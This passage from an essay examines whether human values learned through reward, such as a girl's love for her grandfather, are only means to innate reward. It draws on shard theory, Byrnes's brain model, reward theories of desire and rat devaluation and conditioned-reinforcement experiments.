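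The baby has an innate circuit that sends a reward signal when she tastes sugar while hungry. She knows nothing about juice. One day she waves her arms at an open juice pouch, some gets into her mouth, and the circuit fires. Credit assignment strengthens the brain activity that led up to the taste, including the activity involved in seeing the pouch and moving her arm. After several accidents like this, she reaches almost by reflex for any pouch in the middle of her view.

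The reflex does nothing for her when the pouch is behind her. Meanwhile, her brain is learning to predict what she will see, hear and feel next. This learning needs no reward, because her brain can check each prediction against what happens next. It gradually gives her a world model, a picture of what exists and what leads to what, in which a pouch still exists when she looks away. When she later remembers the pouch behind her, she turns round and drinks. The reward now strengthens the thought that made her turn, which was about juice, since no pouch was in sight. After enough such episodes, the idea of juice comes to influence her actions on its own. As a toddler she can think of the kitchen, predict that going there will lead to juice, and set off.

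Pope and Turner say that a shard "bids" for plans. They mean that when the toddler's world model predicts that a plan will end in juice, the juice shard makes her more likely to adopt it. If her father has told her not to drink juice before dinner, a shard that formed around his approval may make her less likely to adopt the plan. Pope and Turner think that a shard has no world model of its own, and that most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat does.

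Suppose she grows up and learns that a surgeon could put a wire in her brain to stimulate the sugar circuit directly. The wire would give her far more reward than juice ever has. But her world model predicts that she will drink less juice once she has the wire, so the juice shard inclines her against the operation. Rewards formed this shard while she was thinking about pouches and kitchens, so they couldn't have made it respond to predictions about a circuit she hadn't heard of.

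The same account can apply to people. In CHAI's example, a woman's reward centre activates when she sees a friend smile, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet him or to tell a joke. She comes to value the friendship. If the girl's love for her grandfather grew this way, reward formed it, but she was never using him to get reward.

Pope and Turner conjecture that credit goes to juice rather than to reward itself because of the order in which the brain learns its concepts. A child has the idea of juice years before she hears of reward circuits. Blocking, which kept the girl from growing attached to her grandfather's new cardigan, would give the same result. By the time the child learns about the circuit, juice already predicts the reward, so no prediction error remains to give the new idea any value.

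This works less well for the taste of juice. The baby feels sweetness from the first sip, before she has any idea of juice as a thing in the world, so credit could just as easily attach to the sweet feeling. Pope and Turner partly accept this. They think people do form values for pleasure itself, and that this helps explain why rewarding experiences seem worth having for their own sake. They add that even people who call themselves hedonists care about many things besides their experiences. Premise 3 could therefore be true of some values. A man who strongly values pleasure may go to parties only because he expects to enjoy them, and for him parties are a means in the ordinary sense.

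Pope and Turner support the theory mainly by showing that it can explain familiar behaviour. Many people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but would not send the price of the shoes to save a child abroad. According to the theory, they differ in their response because they have mostly been rewarded for helping children face to face. Such explanations are easy to construct after the fact. Pope and Turner admit that they could not have predicted how many volunteers would obey orders to give electric shocks in Stanley Milgram's experiments, and they mention a pigeon study whose results seem to count against the theory.

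The wire example is not evidence either, because it assumes that the woman values juice and so will refuse the wire. If she values the sweet feeling instead, she may well accept it. Drugs are the closest real test. Most people who have heard how good heroin feels never try it, which fits the theory, but a careful hedonist might also refuse it because of the misery that tends to follow.

### Scoring thoughts

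Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has a model of the brain in which innate circuitry stays much more closely involved. When a person's cortex produces the thought "I'll go to the gym", hundreds or perhaps thousands of learned predictors respond. Each forecasts one innate signal or reaction, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or tears. One of them, which Byrnes places in the striatum, estimates how good the thought is overall.

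These forecasts go to largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also receive direct information about pain, hunger and the like. The circuits either accept the learned guess as the final score or replace it with a different one. If the final score is high, the thought persists and begins to control her muscles, but if it is low, the thought fades and another replaces it, perhaps "What if I went to the café instead?" The overall guess improves by learning from the final score, while each of the other predictors learns from the signal it was forecasting.

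A salt experiment shows why Byrnes includes the override. Rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they recoiled from the lever. Experimenters then gave them drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, though they had never tasted the salty water while craving salt. Byrnes's interpretation is that the learned guess still rated the lever as bad, but another predictor forecast the taste of salt, and innate circuits in a salt-starved rat score that forecast highly.

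The person's wants don't seem to be means to her innate drives. Byrnes describes reinforcement as turning a drive such as hunger into an explicit desire, such as lunch at McDonald's, which planning then turns into a walk to the bus stop. The walk is a means to lunch, since she would stay at home if she heard that the restaurant had closed, but she doesn't eat lunch in order to satisfy her hypothalamus. Byrnes also warns against treating the learned and innate parts of the brain as two agents with rival aims, and compares them to two interlocking gears. If this is right, innate circuits have no ends for her wants to serve.

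Byrnes's model differs from shard theory on one point that helps the defender of premise 3. Turner denies that shards are usually predictions of reward. He thinks past reward shaped them and that they then influence decisions. In Byrnes's model, a thought's score predicts the output of innate circuits. When the girl thinks of Sunday, her thought is about her grandfather, but its score predicts signals in her own brain. This would show that she is after the signals only if she were visiting him to obtain a high score. In the model, the score affects whether she goes, and it has done so before she leaves.

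### Desire as a state of the reward system

Some philosophers tie wanting more closely to reward than this. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that to want something for its own sake just is for one's brain to treat it as a reward. Their book *In Praise of Desire* treats such desires as a natural kind, a real category of brain state that science can investigate. On this theory, these states are defined by their part in reward learning, not by the impulses to act, feelings and shifts of attention that they commonly cause.

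Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells the example of Juan, a beginner dancing with a skilled partner. He steps back at the right moment, she smiles, and his brain releases a signal that reinforces that step. If the smile has this effect because it shows her approval, then Juan wants her approval for its own sake, even if he has never thought of it as a goal.

This gives premise 3 its best defence. A baby whose brain treats sweetness as a reward already wants sweetness, so she has an end, even though she knows nothing about signals. Later, the sound of her grandfather's doorbell leads the girl's brain to expect reward but is not itself a reward, so the theory implies that she doesn't want to hear it for its own sake. If his company, too, only predicts biscuits, warmth and play, then she wants those for their own sake but not his company, however eagerly she runs ahead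 to ring the bell.

On Schroeder's account of the child and her mother, repeated association can turn a predictor of reward into a reward in its own right, so Arpaly and Schroeder don't have to say that every learned value is like the bell. Their theory can distinguish a girl for whom Grandad's company has become rewarding in itself from one who behaves the same way but for whom it still only predicts later rewards.

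Pober, a philosopher of mind, agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system but thinks they have picked the wrong states. The system constantly estimates both how much reward it is receiving now and how much it can expect next. Pober ties desires to expected reward, while Arpaly and Schroeder tie them to received reward.

Pober illustrates the difference with two examples. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a boy. As an adult he buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On the received-reward view, Marge seems to have wanted frog legs all along, and Homer seems not to have wanted his Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder can soften the first result by saying that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't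 know that frog legs do. Pober finds it more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire for frog legs during the meal and that Homer wanted the bar until he bit into it.

| Case | If desire follows received reward | If desire follows expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Marge, before her first frog leg | Wants it, or something it contains | Doesn't want it yet |
| Homer, unwrapping the Milky Way | Doesn't want it | Wants it |
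| Addict whose brain expects more from the drug than it delivers | Wants it less than the craving suggests | Wants it as much as the craving suggests |
| Girl whose brain expects reward from her grandfather's company, though it no longer brings any | Doesn't want his company for itself | Wants his company for itself |

The last row applies the two theories to the girl, where they lead to opposite conclusions about her love. If desire follows received reward, an outdated forecast draws her to the flat. Arpaly and Schroeder argue similarly that drugs inflate the expectations of an addict's brain, which adds a force to her behaviour that does not come from her desires and makes her less to blame for it. On Pober's theory, the inflated expectation is part of the desire, so that excuse fails. By the same reasoning, the girl's eagerness is a genuine desire for her grandfather's company.

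Pober's main argument is about timing. A desire moves a person to get something, so it has to be active before she gets it. Received reward changes only once she has it, whereas expected reward rises as soon as she sees a chance of getting it. This is persuasive if what moves a person to act must be the desire itself. But Arpaly and Schroeder deliberately define desires apart from their effects, so they could answer that a desire causes the expectation, which then moves her to act.

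They also object that an expectation can be true or false, while a desire cannot. Pober replies that a desire and a belief can have the same content but call for different responses. If he wants sun in Boston tomorrow and has a machine that controls the weather, he should switch it on. If he believes it will be sunny and wakes to grey skies, he should change his mind. The brain can therefore use a prediction as a desire, so long as it doesn't treat the prediction as a belief.

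This helps the girl only up to a point. In a 1992 experiment by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues, monkeys earned apple juice by pressing a lever when a light blinked. Early in training, their dopamine system responded when the juice arrived, but later it responded to the light instead. Pober thinks the monkeys still wanted the juice, not the light, because wanting juice consists in being set up to respond in this way to signs of juice. So if the girl's brain responds to her grandfather as a sign of biscuits, then even on Pober's theory she wants biscuits. Her love counts as a desire for his company only if her brain expects his company itself to be rewarding.

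Both theories face doubts unrelated to learned values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory that defines desire by reward learning implies that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, missing them or doing anything to bring them about. Supporters can reply that science sometimes finds a category to be different from what everyone supposed. Pober himself notes that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain circuits in question calculate reward at all. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that identifying a person's values with the expected value of actions or the intrinsic reward of outcomes gives an incomplete picture. She also looks for values in how a mind divides up the possibilities it considers.

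### Sweetness as an estimate

Sweetness, the clearest example so far of something a person wants for its own sake, may be a stand-in for nutrients. An animal needs nutrients, but its gut takes a long time to measure them, and by then it is hard to tell which action provided them. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan (2022) proposes in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* that the pleasure of a sweet taste is a quick first estimate of what the gut will measure later.

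He models this by adding a hint to temporal-difference learning. Let φ(s) (phi) be an innate guess at the worth of the situation s. If γ is 1, the rule becomes

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[R + φ(s′) − φ(s) + V(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose a hungry woman eats something with a sweetness of 1 and has learned nothing about it yet, so every V is 0. When she tastes it, φ rises from 0 to 1. The error is 1, and whatever led her to eat it gets credit at once. Hours later the nutrients arrive, giving a reward R of 1, and φ falls back to 0. The error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the early credit stands. If the food contains no nutrients, R is 0 and the error is −1. Over many meals this correction spreads back to the moment of tasting and cancels the early credit.

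The guess speeds up learning without changing the values finally learned. In Dayan's simulations, a morsel was available on 30 per cent of trials and its nutrients registered nine steps after it appeared, so the true value of the starting point was 0.3. Ordinary temporal-difference learning reached this value slowly, and a well-chosen φ made it much faster. Dayan also simulated three foods whose taste and nutrition don't match. His rule implies that the value of each food, once tasted, will settle as follows.

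| Food | Sweetness (φ) | Nutrition | Worth at the first taste | Learned correction (V) | Worth after long experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland but nourishing | 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Very sweet but empty | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nourishing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Experimenters can separate taste from nutrition by letting an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers another straight into its stomach. Dayan reads the results as broadly supporting his division. Signals from the mouth and nose drive "liking", which researchers judge from the animal's facial reactions. Signals from the gut, which reach the dopamine system through the vagus nerve, have more influence on how much the animal then consumes.

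If Dayan is right, a sweet taste predicts nutrition roughly as the light predicted juice in the earlier example. The main difference is that the woman was born with the guess that sweet food is nutritious, but had to learn about the light. People enjoy cake for its own sake, and a woman with a slice of cake would not trade it for a tasteless paste with the same nutrients. This is a problem for the view that friendship was only ever a means because it was valuable as a predictor of sweetness. By that standard, the pleasure of sweetness would be only a means too, because it predicts nutrients.

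So a want can be an estimate of something else without being a means to it. Nutrition explains why people enjoy cake, but it is an end for hardly anyone at a birthday party. A defender could still insist that it is the real end and that cake and friendship both serve it, but that would confuse the cause of the pleasure with people's ends. Dayan suggests that a similar account may apply to beauty. If so, aesthetic pleasure would also be an early estimate of some later value that the person enjoying a painting isn't thinking about.

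### Reward as evidence

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, the sequel to their essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values*, AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell treat reward signals as evidence from which a person learns what she values. Suppose a woman thinks she wants power, then finds herself squeamish about stepping on people to get it. Looking back, she realizes she would have felt the same at any earlier time, so she has learned more about her values rather than changed them.

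Evidence can also mislead. If half of a television screen turns blue, the viewer blames the television rather than supposing that half of the actor has turned blue. Similarly, a person who feels a drug rush and knows what drugs do to the brain can decide that something is interfering with her reward signals, rather than that the drug is what she has always valued. On this view, her values are no more a means to reward than her belief that it rained is a means to the wet pavement that convinced her.

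Wentworth and Lorell compare the values that reward is evidence of to a fictional character. Nobody can meet Harry Potter, but people can learn about him and make predictions, because thousands of pages and film scenes fit together as descriptions of one boy. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly summarizes their many reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell accept that reward signals might not fit together so neatly.

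If a woman's values are whatever best summarizes her reward signals, then reward partly determines what she values, even though it is not what she is after. What the salt-starved rats value likewise depends on how their reward signals are summarized. One could say that the rats first disvalued salt and then valued it, or, as a reader of the post suggests, that they valued a healthy balance in their bodies throughout. By the post's criterion, the more compact description is better, but neither description makes salt a means to a reward signal.

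Another reader objects to the treatment of drugs. Some users say the drug has hijacked them and others say they love it, though the rush may be the same. The reader thinks the difference is whether a person likes the thought of herself pursuing the drug. If so, when she dismisses the rush as bad evidence, she is already expressing something she values, and she did not learn which rewards to trust from reward alone.

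The philosopher Peter Carruthers also thinks that pleasure carries information, but about adaptive value, which is roughly how good or bad something is for survival and reproduction. His *Pleasure and Desire* describes a desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. When the girl considers a Sunday visit, imagining it gives her some pleasure at that moment, and the pleasure becomes part of how she represents the visit. Her desire can be wrong, as a belief can, if the visit is worth less than the pleasure suggests.

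This comes closer to hedonism than shard theory does, because the girl represents the visit as pleasant. It still differs from Garson's inferential hedonism, because the pleasure comes with picturing her grandfather. She doesn't start from a wish for pleasure and work out that a visit would supply it.

### Target states and success metrics

Much of the dispute comes from using "end" to mean both a target state and a success metric. A target state is a situation that an agent represents and acts to bring about. A success metric is a measure of how well things are going, whether or not the agent knows about it. Suppose a boy wants to play a waltz for his sister's wedding, and his piano teacher secretly marks every lesson and assigns more of whatever earned good marks. The marks shape how he plays, and after a year they may have shaped which pieces he loves, but his target is still the waltz.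 If he finds the mark book and starts playing only what will score well, scoring well on the metric has become his target.

Innate reward is a success metric from the start, because it strengthens some thoughts and actions over others. Premise 3 assumes that it was also a target. Suppose a woman gives the thought of fetching juice a 6 out of 10 and the thought of the wire a 1, because lying in bed with a wire in her head doesn't appeal to her. She also knows that her reward circuits would produce a 6 if she drank the juice and a 10 if she had the wire. She fetches the juice if she follows the scores her plans get now, but gets the wire if she aims for the highest score later. Reward may have trained her present scores in both cases, but it is her target only in the second.

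Shard theory and Byrnes's model both describe people as mostly following present scores, but people can also aim at later ones. For example, a man who pours a whisky to lift his mood, and would take a pill instead if it worked faster, is aiming at pleasure, and the whisky is a means in the full sense. Reward learning allows this but doesn't require every value to begin that way.

### When "instrumental" is literally true

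According to inferential hedonism, every value except pleasure is literally instrumental, since people want everything else because they believe it will please them. Under shard theory, Byrnes's model and the view of reward as evidence, a value is literally instrumental only when a person wants something for what she thinks it will bring. In all other cases, "instrumental" describes how the value was learned. Reward strengthened it because of what the value had led to, but the person was not seeking reward.

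The reward theory of desire, in either version, is between these positions. On this theory, babies have real ends, such as sweetness, so their early wants can be means to something. But a learned want is a means to sweetness only if the child sees the connection and acts on it. If her brain has merely come to expect reward from someone, she has an intrinsic desire for his company, a desire for what it predicts, or perhaps no desire that the theory recognizes, but she doesn't want his company as a means in any of these cases.

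The difference is therefore whether the value ever depended on a belief about results, which is a fact about each person's history that no general theory of reward can supply. At five, the girl may well have said that she wanted to go to her grandfather's for the biscuits. If she meant it, the visits were a means to the biscuits, though her fondness for him need not have been one.

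## Whether learned values outlast the reward that formed them

However the girl's love for her grandfather began, it is a leftover only if it has outlasted whatever taught her to love him. Nobody could test this by spoiling a child's biscuits and following her for years, but psychologists have done something similar with rats. In a devaluation test, they teach an animal that a cue, such as a light, comes before food. They then spoil the food, often by making the animal sick after it eats, and check whether it still wants the cue.

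### Working for a cue after the food has gone bad

A rat that has often seen a light come on before food will later press a lever that turns on the light, even if no food follows. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Rigoli asks whether it shows that the light has become an acquired incentive, something initially neutral that the rat has learned to want for its own sake. The pressing alone doesn't show this, because the rat may still be hoping for food.

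Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues tested that possibility in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus* (2005). According to Rigoli, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. They introduced a lever that turned on the cue only after this, and the rats still pressed it.

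The rats were given the lever only after they fell sick, and it never gave them sugar. This matters because rats that had pressed it for sugar before the sickness might have carried on out of habit. The lever produced only a sign of a food they no longer wanted, so expecting that food gave them no reason to press.

Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, ran a similar experiment on 11 rats. For two to three weeks, a 30-second cue came before three flavoured sugar pellets. One group of rats then ate the pellets in their home cages and got an injection of lithium chloride straight afterwards. After two or three rounds, they refused the pellets. The other group got the pellets and injections on different days and kept eating the pellets. In the test, each rat had a lever and a chain, one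 of which turned on the food cue for a second while the other turned on a control cue.

Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue than for the control cue (p = 0.043). Spoiling the pellets made no detectable difference (p > 0.62). Eleven rats are too few to establish that the cue kept all of its appeal, but 12 other healthy rats behaved similarly, and their preference for the food cue grew from day to day whether or not their pellets had been spoiled. The group's chapter in *Pleasures of the Brain* (2010), which also draws on a follow-up paper from 2008, reports the same result.

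Another experiment by the group makes it less likely that rats that fell sick in their home cages simply didn't connect the sickness with the test box. Suppose a light has come to signal grape pellets. The researchers now sound a tone along with the light and deliver banana pellets, which rats like just as much. Because the rats expected something equally good, blocking keeps the tone from gaining any general value, as it kept the girl from becoming attached to her grandfather's cardigan. But the flavour is a surprise, so the tone becomes a sign of banana. Five rats worked for a cue of this kind about as hard as for an ordinary food cue. In a companion study, healthy rats stopped working entirely for such a cue once the researchers had spoiled the pellets.

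A cue can attract a rat because it signals a particular food, or in a way that no longer depends on that food. Brain damage can remove the first kind of attraction and leave the second. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, lost interest in a cue that signalled only a flavour but still worked for an ordinary food cue. Rats with damage to the amygdala, a structure deeper in the brain, did not work for the ordinary cue either, although they had learned normally that food followed it.

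Rigoli concludes that the ordinary cue had become an end for the rats. In his view, they cached a value for it during training and later used that value as the worth of the cue itself when deciding what to do. He considers the objection that a cached value can't be the worth of an end, and replies that anyone who accepts that ends can be learned must accept something like this.

The rats may instead have expected something good without expecting those pellets in particular, because a cached value doesn't record which food it came from. Spoiling one food would not remove that expectation. The devaluation test therefore shows that the rats weren't after the original food, but not that they wanted the cue for its own sake. If their interest came only from an outdated estimate of reward, it should fade as they repeatedly meet the cue and get nothing good.

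### Two steps from the food

Most human values are less directly linked to food than a cue that comes just before a meal. Rigoli describes a 1980 study in which Robert Rescorla tested a less direct link. Animals first learned that a visual cue came before food. They then heard a tone before the visual cue, with no food. Finally, Rescorla made the food unappealing by feeding the animals until they were full or by making them sick. They stopped responding to the visual cue but continued to respond to the tone.

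Neither pure planning nor pure caching predicts this result. A learner that only plans would lose interest in both cues at once, while one that only caches would keep responding to both until new experience changed their cached values. Rescorla's animals seem to have valued the nearer cue mainly as a sign of food, and the tone in a way that no longer depended on food.

The same thing happens with fear. Rats learned that one cue came before an electric shock and that a second cue came before the first. Researchers then presented the first cue without shocks until the rats stopped fearing it, but the rats still feared the second.

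These results suggest that a value may be harder to change the more steps it is removed from innate reward. They don't show that the value would last, because the animals had had little chance to learn that the second cue no longer predicted anything important to them. Salivating or freezing at a cue is also different from trying to obtain it. Rigoli points out that nobody has yet tested whether animals will work for a cue two steps from food after the food has lost its value.

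He suggests why evolution might have favoured values that persist in this way. Planning far ahead is laborious, so a person for whom money nearly always leads to good things can save effort by pursuing money without working out what it will lead to. Rechecking every time would use up the effort saved, so people who rely on such shortcuts will sometimes keep pursuing things that no longer lead to anything good.

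### Extinction and return

If researchers keep presenting a cue without food, animals gradually stop working for it. Rigoli reports that this process, called extinction, affects conditioned reinforcers as it does other learned responses. So the animals in Parkinson's experiment could keep working for the cue after the sugar lost its value, but stop after the cue had appeared enough times without any reward. The cue's value would then outlast the sugar's but still depend on reward in the long run.

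Extinction doesn't erase what an animal has learned. In *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse*, mice took about 12 sessions to learn a response for reward and about eight to give it up once the reward stopped. The researchers then revived the response in three ways, and the mice made about seven to ten more responses, out of a possible 30, than in their last session without reward.

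Sometimes the response returns when the animal meets the cue in a new place. Rigoli calls this reinstatement, though many psychologists call it renewal and use "reinstatement" for a return caused by receiving the reward again. In spontaneous recovery, the response returns after a delay, even though the animal's surroundings seem unchanged. Some researchers think the passage of time itself acts as a change of setting.

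The girl might grow bored at her grandfather's flat after months without biscuits or games, yet be delighted to meet him at the seaside. Her boredom would then have been a learned response to Sundays at the flat, and her fondness for him would have survived. This is possible, but Rigoli says nobody knows whether acquired incentives return the way simpler conditioned responses do. A return is also evidence of a lasting value only if no reward has set it off. If she is pleased to see him because he has just bought her an ice cream, she may be starting to grow fond of him again.

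### Finding out that food has lost its worth

Rats may also keep working for something because they haven't learned that it is no longer worth having. In a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of them eat their fill. In a test where pressing produced no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, the full rats gave up after a few trials. They had eaten this food only when hungry, so they had to eat it while full to learn that it was worth less to them in that state.

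The reverse also happens. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes rats that learned while hungry to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When researchers tested the rats thirsty, the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

Sickness can change behaviour without a further reminder. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1981 experiment by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar and then came to associate sugar with nausea. When they returned to the lever, with no sugar available, they pressed it less. They were acting on what they now knew about sugar, so the pressing was still a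 means to it. Unlike Balleine's full rats, they had also learned from experience that their food had become unpleasant.

Balleine noticed that his full rats kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap to where the food arrived. In the same session, they acted as though they both did and didn't want the food. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists* reports a similar result in rats that had learned to associate their food with sickness. They pressed the lever as often as other rats did but visited the food tray less.

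Byrnes thinks the difference is how soon the animal expects to eat. In his model, innate circuits can compare a forecast of taste with the body's present needs, but the forecast is strong only when the taste is seconds away. The rat therefore relies on a general estimate it learned when hungry when it is at the lever, while at the flap the forecast of food is strong enough for the innate circuits to reject it. Byrnes acknowledges that the smell of food behind the flap could also explain the result, but he cites a later study in which experience with the food mattered more for distant consequences than for almost immediate ones.

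If he is right, people should be slowest to update plans whose rewards take longest to arrive. A woman might book a beach holiday every January and remember only once she is on the beach that she hasn't enjoyed one for years. Her wish for the holiday has outlasted her enjoyment of it, but she might lose that wish if she looked honestly at last summer's photographs.

### Practice and habit

Long practice can make an action less sensitive to what it produces. Rigoli notes that rats often keep pressing for spoiled food after long training but not after short training. Iguchi and colleagues (2017) found a more complicated pattern in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*. They trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for two, eight or 16 days, then let them eat either the food they had been working for or ordinary chow for an hour. The rats trained for eight days pressed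 less after filling up on the food they had worked for, but those trained for two or 16 days did not.

Such persistence may be habit with no value behind it, as with the rats that kept cleaning their ears. In the study that compared lever pressing with visits to the food tray, researchers had earlier given the rats amphetamine, which makes habits form faster. Rats that got no second drug kept pressing the lever while no food came, but they cut back when pressing again brought the food that had made them sick.

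Rats that also received eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing as often as rats whose food was still good. They behaved like the imaginary juice drinker whose learning had stopped, although the drug may have had other effects. Rats that did not receive eticlopride pressed less as experience corrected their habit.

All this concerns the action that produces food. Rigoli says nobody has tested whether longer training also makes a cue better able to keep its own value after the food is spoiled. This matters for human values because the girl has spent years getting to know her grandfather, while Burke's rats had a few weeks with a light.

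### A hated cue that became attractive

The Dead Sea salt experiment raises a different problem for the idea of leftovers. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with at least 50 pairings of a lever and a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The lever came to repel the rats. The researchers then induced a craving for salt and, the next day, showed the rats the lever without any salt water. The craving drew the rats to the lever.

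The rats sniffed and nibbled the lever the first time it appeared that day, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Another lever, which signalled sugar, was no more attractive than before, and the rats almost completely ignored a third, which signalled nothing, so the craving had not simply made all levers more attractive.

After several days with free access to salt, the rats no longer needed it. They were no longer attracted to the salt lever, and their aversion to it partly returned. They hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the craving, so they could not have relearned their dislike by tasting it again.

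Robinson and Berridge explain the switch by combining what a rat has learned with its present state. If we leave out anything that might happen later, their formula for the pull of a cue is

pull = r + log κ

where r is the learned value and κ (kappa) represents the state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals r. Suppose r is −2. If a craving raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the pull becomes −2 + 3 = 1, and the rat approaches something it used to avoid. The formula doesn't explain why only the salt lever benefited. For that, the rat must also remember that this lever, unlike the others, meant salt.

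The rats had learned what the lever signalled, and their present need determined whether they wanted it. The lever had never brought any reward, so its attraction was not a leftover of earlier reward. This counts against the view that a learned want can only reflect past reward. It also counts against the idea that learned wants always persist, since this one disappeared along with the need. But the finding is about salt, which animals die without, and an experimenter cannot inject a person to create a similar bodily need for honesty.

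### Likes and ethical values in people

People also acquire likes through pairing. In studies of evaluative conditioning, participants see something neutral, such as an unfamiliar face, together with something pleasant or unpleasant, and then rate how much they like the neutral thing. A 2010 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues combined 214 studies and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation.

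Some psychologists have argued that these likes resist extinction, so that people still like the face after seeing it many times without anything pleasant following. This would make sense if liking the face didn't involve predicting something pleasant, because experience would then have no prediction to correct. But the meta-analysis found smaller effects after extinction than before it, so the resistance seems partial at best. These results also may not apply to love, which is very different from a slight preference for one stranger's face over another.

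Food cues may lose their influence on people more readily than on rats. A cue for a food can make rats work harder for it even after the food has become unpleasant. Eder (2016), in *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*, found that this effect disappeared in people when the food had become unpleasant enough.

The best evidence that human values last comes from studies that follow people over many years. According to Rigoli, a large body of research suggests that people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them as adults. He takes this as a hint that acquired incentives may form early and then resist change, though a radical change in someone's life can still alter them.

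A value that lasts for decades may still be rewarded, so its stability doesn't show that it has outlasted its reward. A woman whose parents praised her for telling the truth may be honest at fifty because her friends trust her and her employer promotes her for it. She may also have chosen friends who like honest people. To test whether the value would last without reward, we would have to follow people who move somewhere that honesty brings them only trouble. If they became less honest, reward had probably been sustaining the value, although they might also have decided that honesty does less good there.

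It is also unclear how anyone could acquire a value as abstract as honesty in this way. Experiments on conditioned reinforcement use lights, tones and other things an animal can see or hear. Rigoli guesses that people generalize from rewarded acts to ideals such as respecting tradition, being generous and being humble, but this is still untested. A girl whose parents praise her for sharing her sweets might come to value sharing sweets, or her parents' approval, without valuing generosity.

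People and ideals may keep their value longer than lights do because they bring many kinds of reward. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought something paired with several rewards, as money is, would become more valuable than something paired with one. The girl's grandfather, who brought her biscuits, warmth and games, would be an example. But Rigoli finds only modest experimental support for Skinner's idea. He has suggested instead that what matters is bringing reward in many different settings, but researchers have yet to test this idea systematically.

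### From cues to human values

A learned value can survive when the original reward is spoiled but fade after long contact with the valued thing without reward, or vice versa, so the two cases need separate columns.

| Learned value | After the first reward loses its worth | After long contact without reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of an ordinary food cue | Lasts | Fades, but may return |
| Response to a cue two steps from food | Lasts | Probably fades |
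| Full rat's interest in a food lever | Lasts until the rat eats while full | Fades |
| Pull of a salt cue during a craving | Ends when the craving ends | Unknown |
| Mild liking for a face | Unclear | Weakens, perhaps not completely |
| Adult ethical values | Unknown | Unknown, since reward seldom stops |

The first two rows are the best evidence for leftovers, but they show only that a learned value can outlast one particular reward. None of the animal experiments shows a value lasting for years while the animal repeatedly encounters what it values without any reward. On present evidence, most of what rats learn to want seems to be sustained by reward in the long run.

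This fits Garson's reinforcement hedonism, which holds that a desire disappears once it is no longer linked to pleasure. The devaluation results don't refute his view, because a cue may become pleasant in itself. When the salt-starved rats saw the lever, more than 80 per cent licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something sweet. If the cue in Burke's experiment gave her rats a little of this pleasure, that could have kept them working for it.

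An animal may be lastingly drawn to a cue without valuing it in the way that people value friendship. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, distinguishes the urge that a cue can trigger from a considered desire for a goal. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. In one study he describes, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After happy faces they poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, and after angry faces they poured less, drank less and were willing to pay less. They reported no change in mood. It would be odd to conclude that seeing happy faces had made people value fruit drinks more.

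Rats that press a lever for a light may be showing an urge of this sort. A person's values also include what she thinks is worth wanting, and she can defend them, plan years ahead for them and regret failing to live up to them. Experiments with lights and levers don't measure any of this. Reflection might make a value last longer than an urge would, because a woman who has decided that honesty matters can remain honest when honesty is no longer rewarded. Reflection might also end a value sooner, if she realizes that she only wanted her father's approval.

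The girl's own case comes closer to the right test. Her grandfather can no longer bake or play, but she still regularly goes to sit with him, so she has every chance to learn that the biscuits and games are over. Her love has outlasted them. But he may still smile when she comes in, and as long as he does, we can't tell whether her love would last without any reward.

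## Whether all human values come from innate reward

Premise 1 is that people learn all their values by reinforcement from innate reward. Whether this is true depends on what innate reward can respond to, and on whether people can also acquire values in other ways. Genes build taste receptors that detect sugar, and they could plausibly also connect those receptors to a reward signal. It is harder to see how they could build a circuit that responds to the affection of one particular old man.

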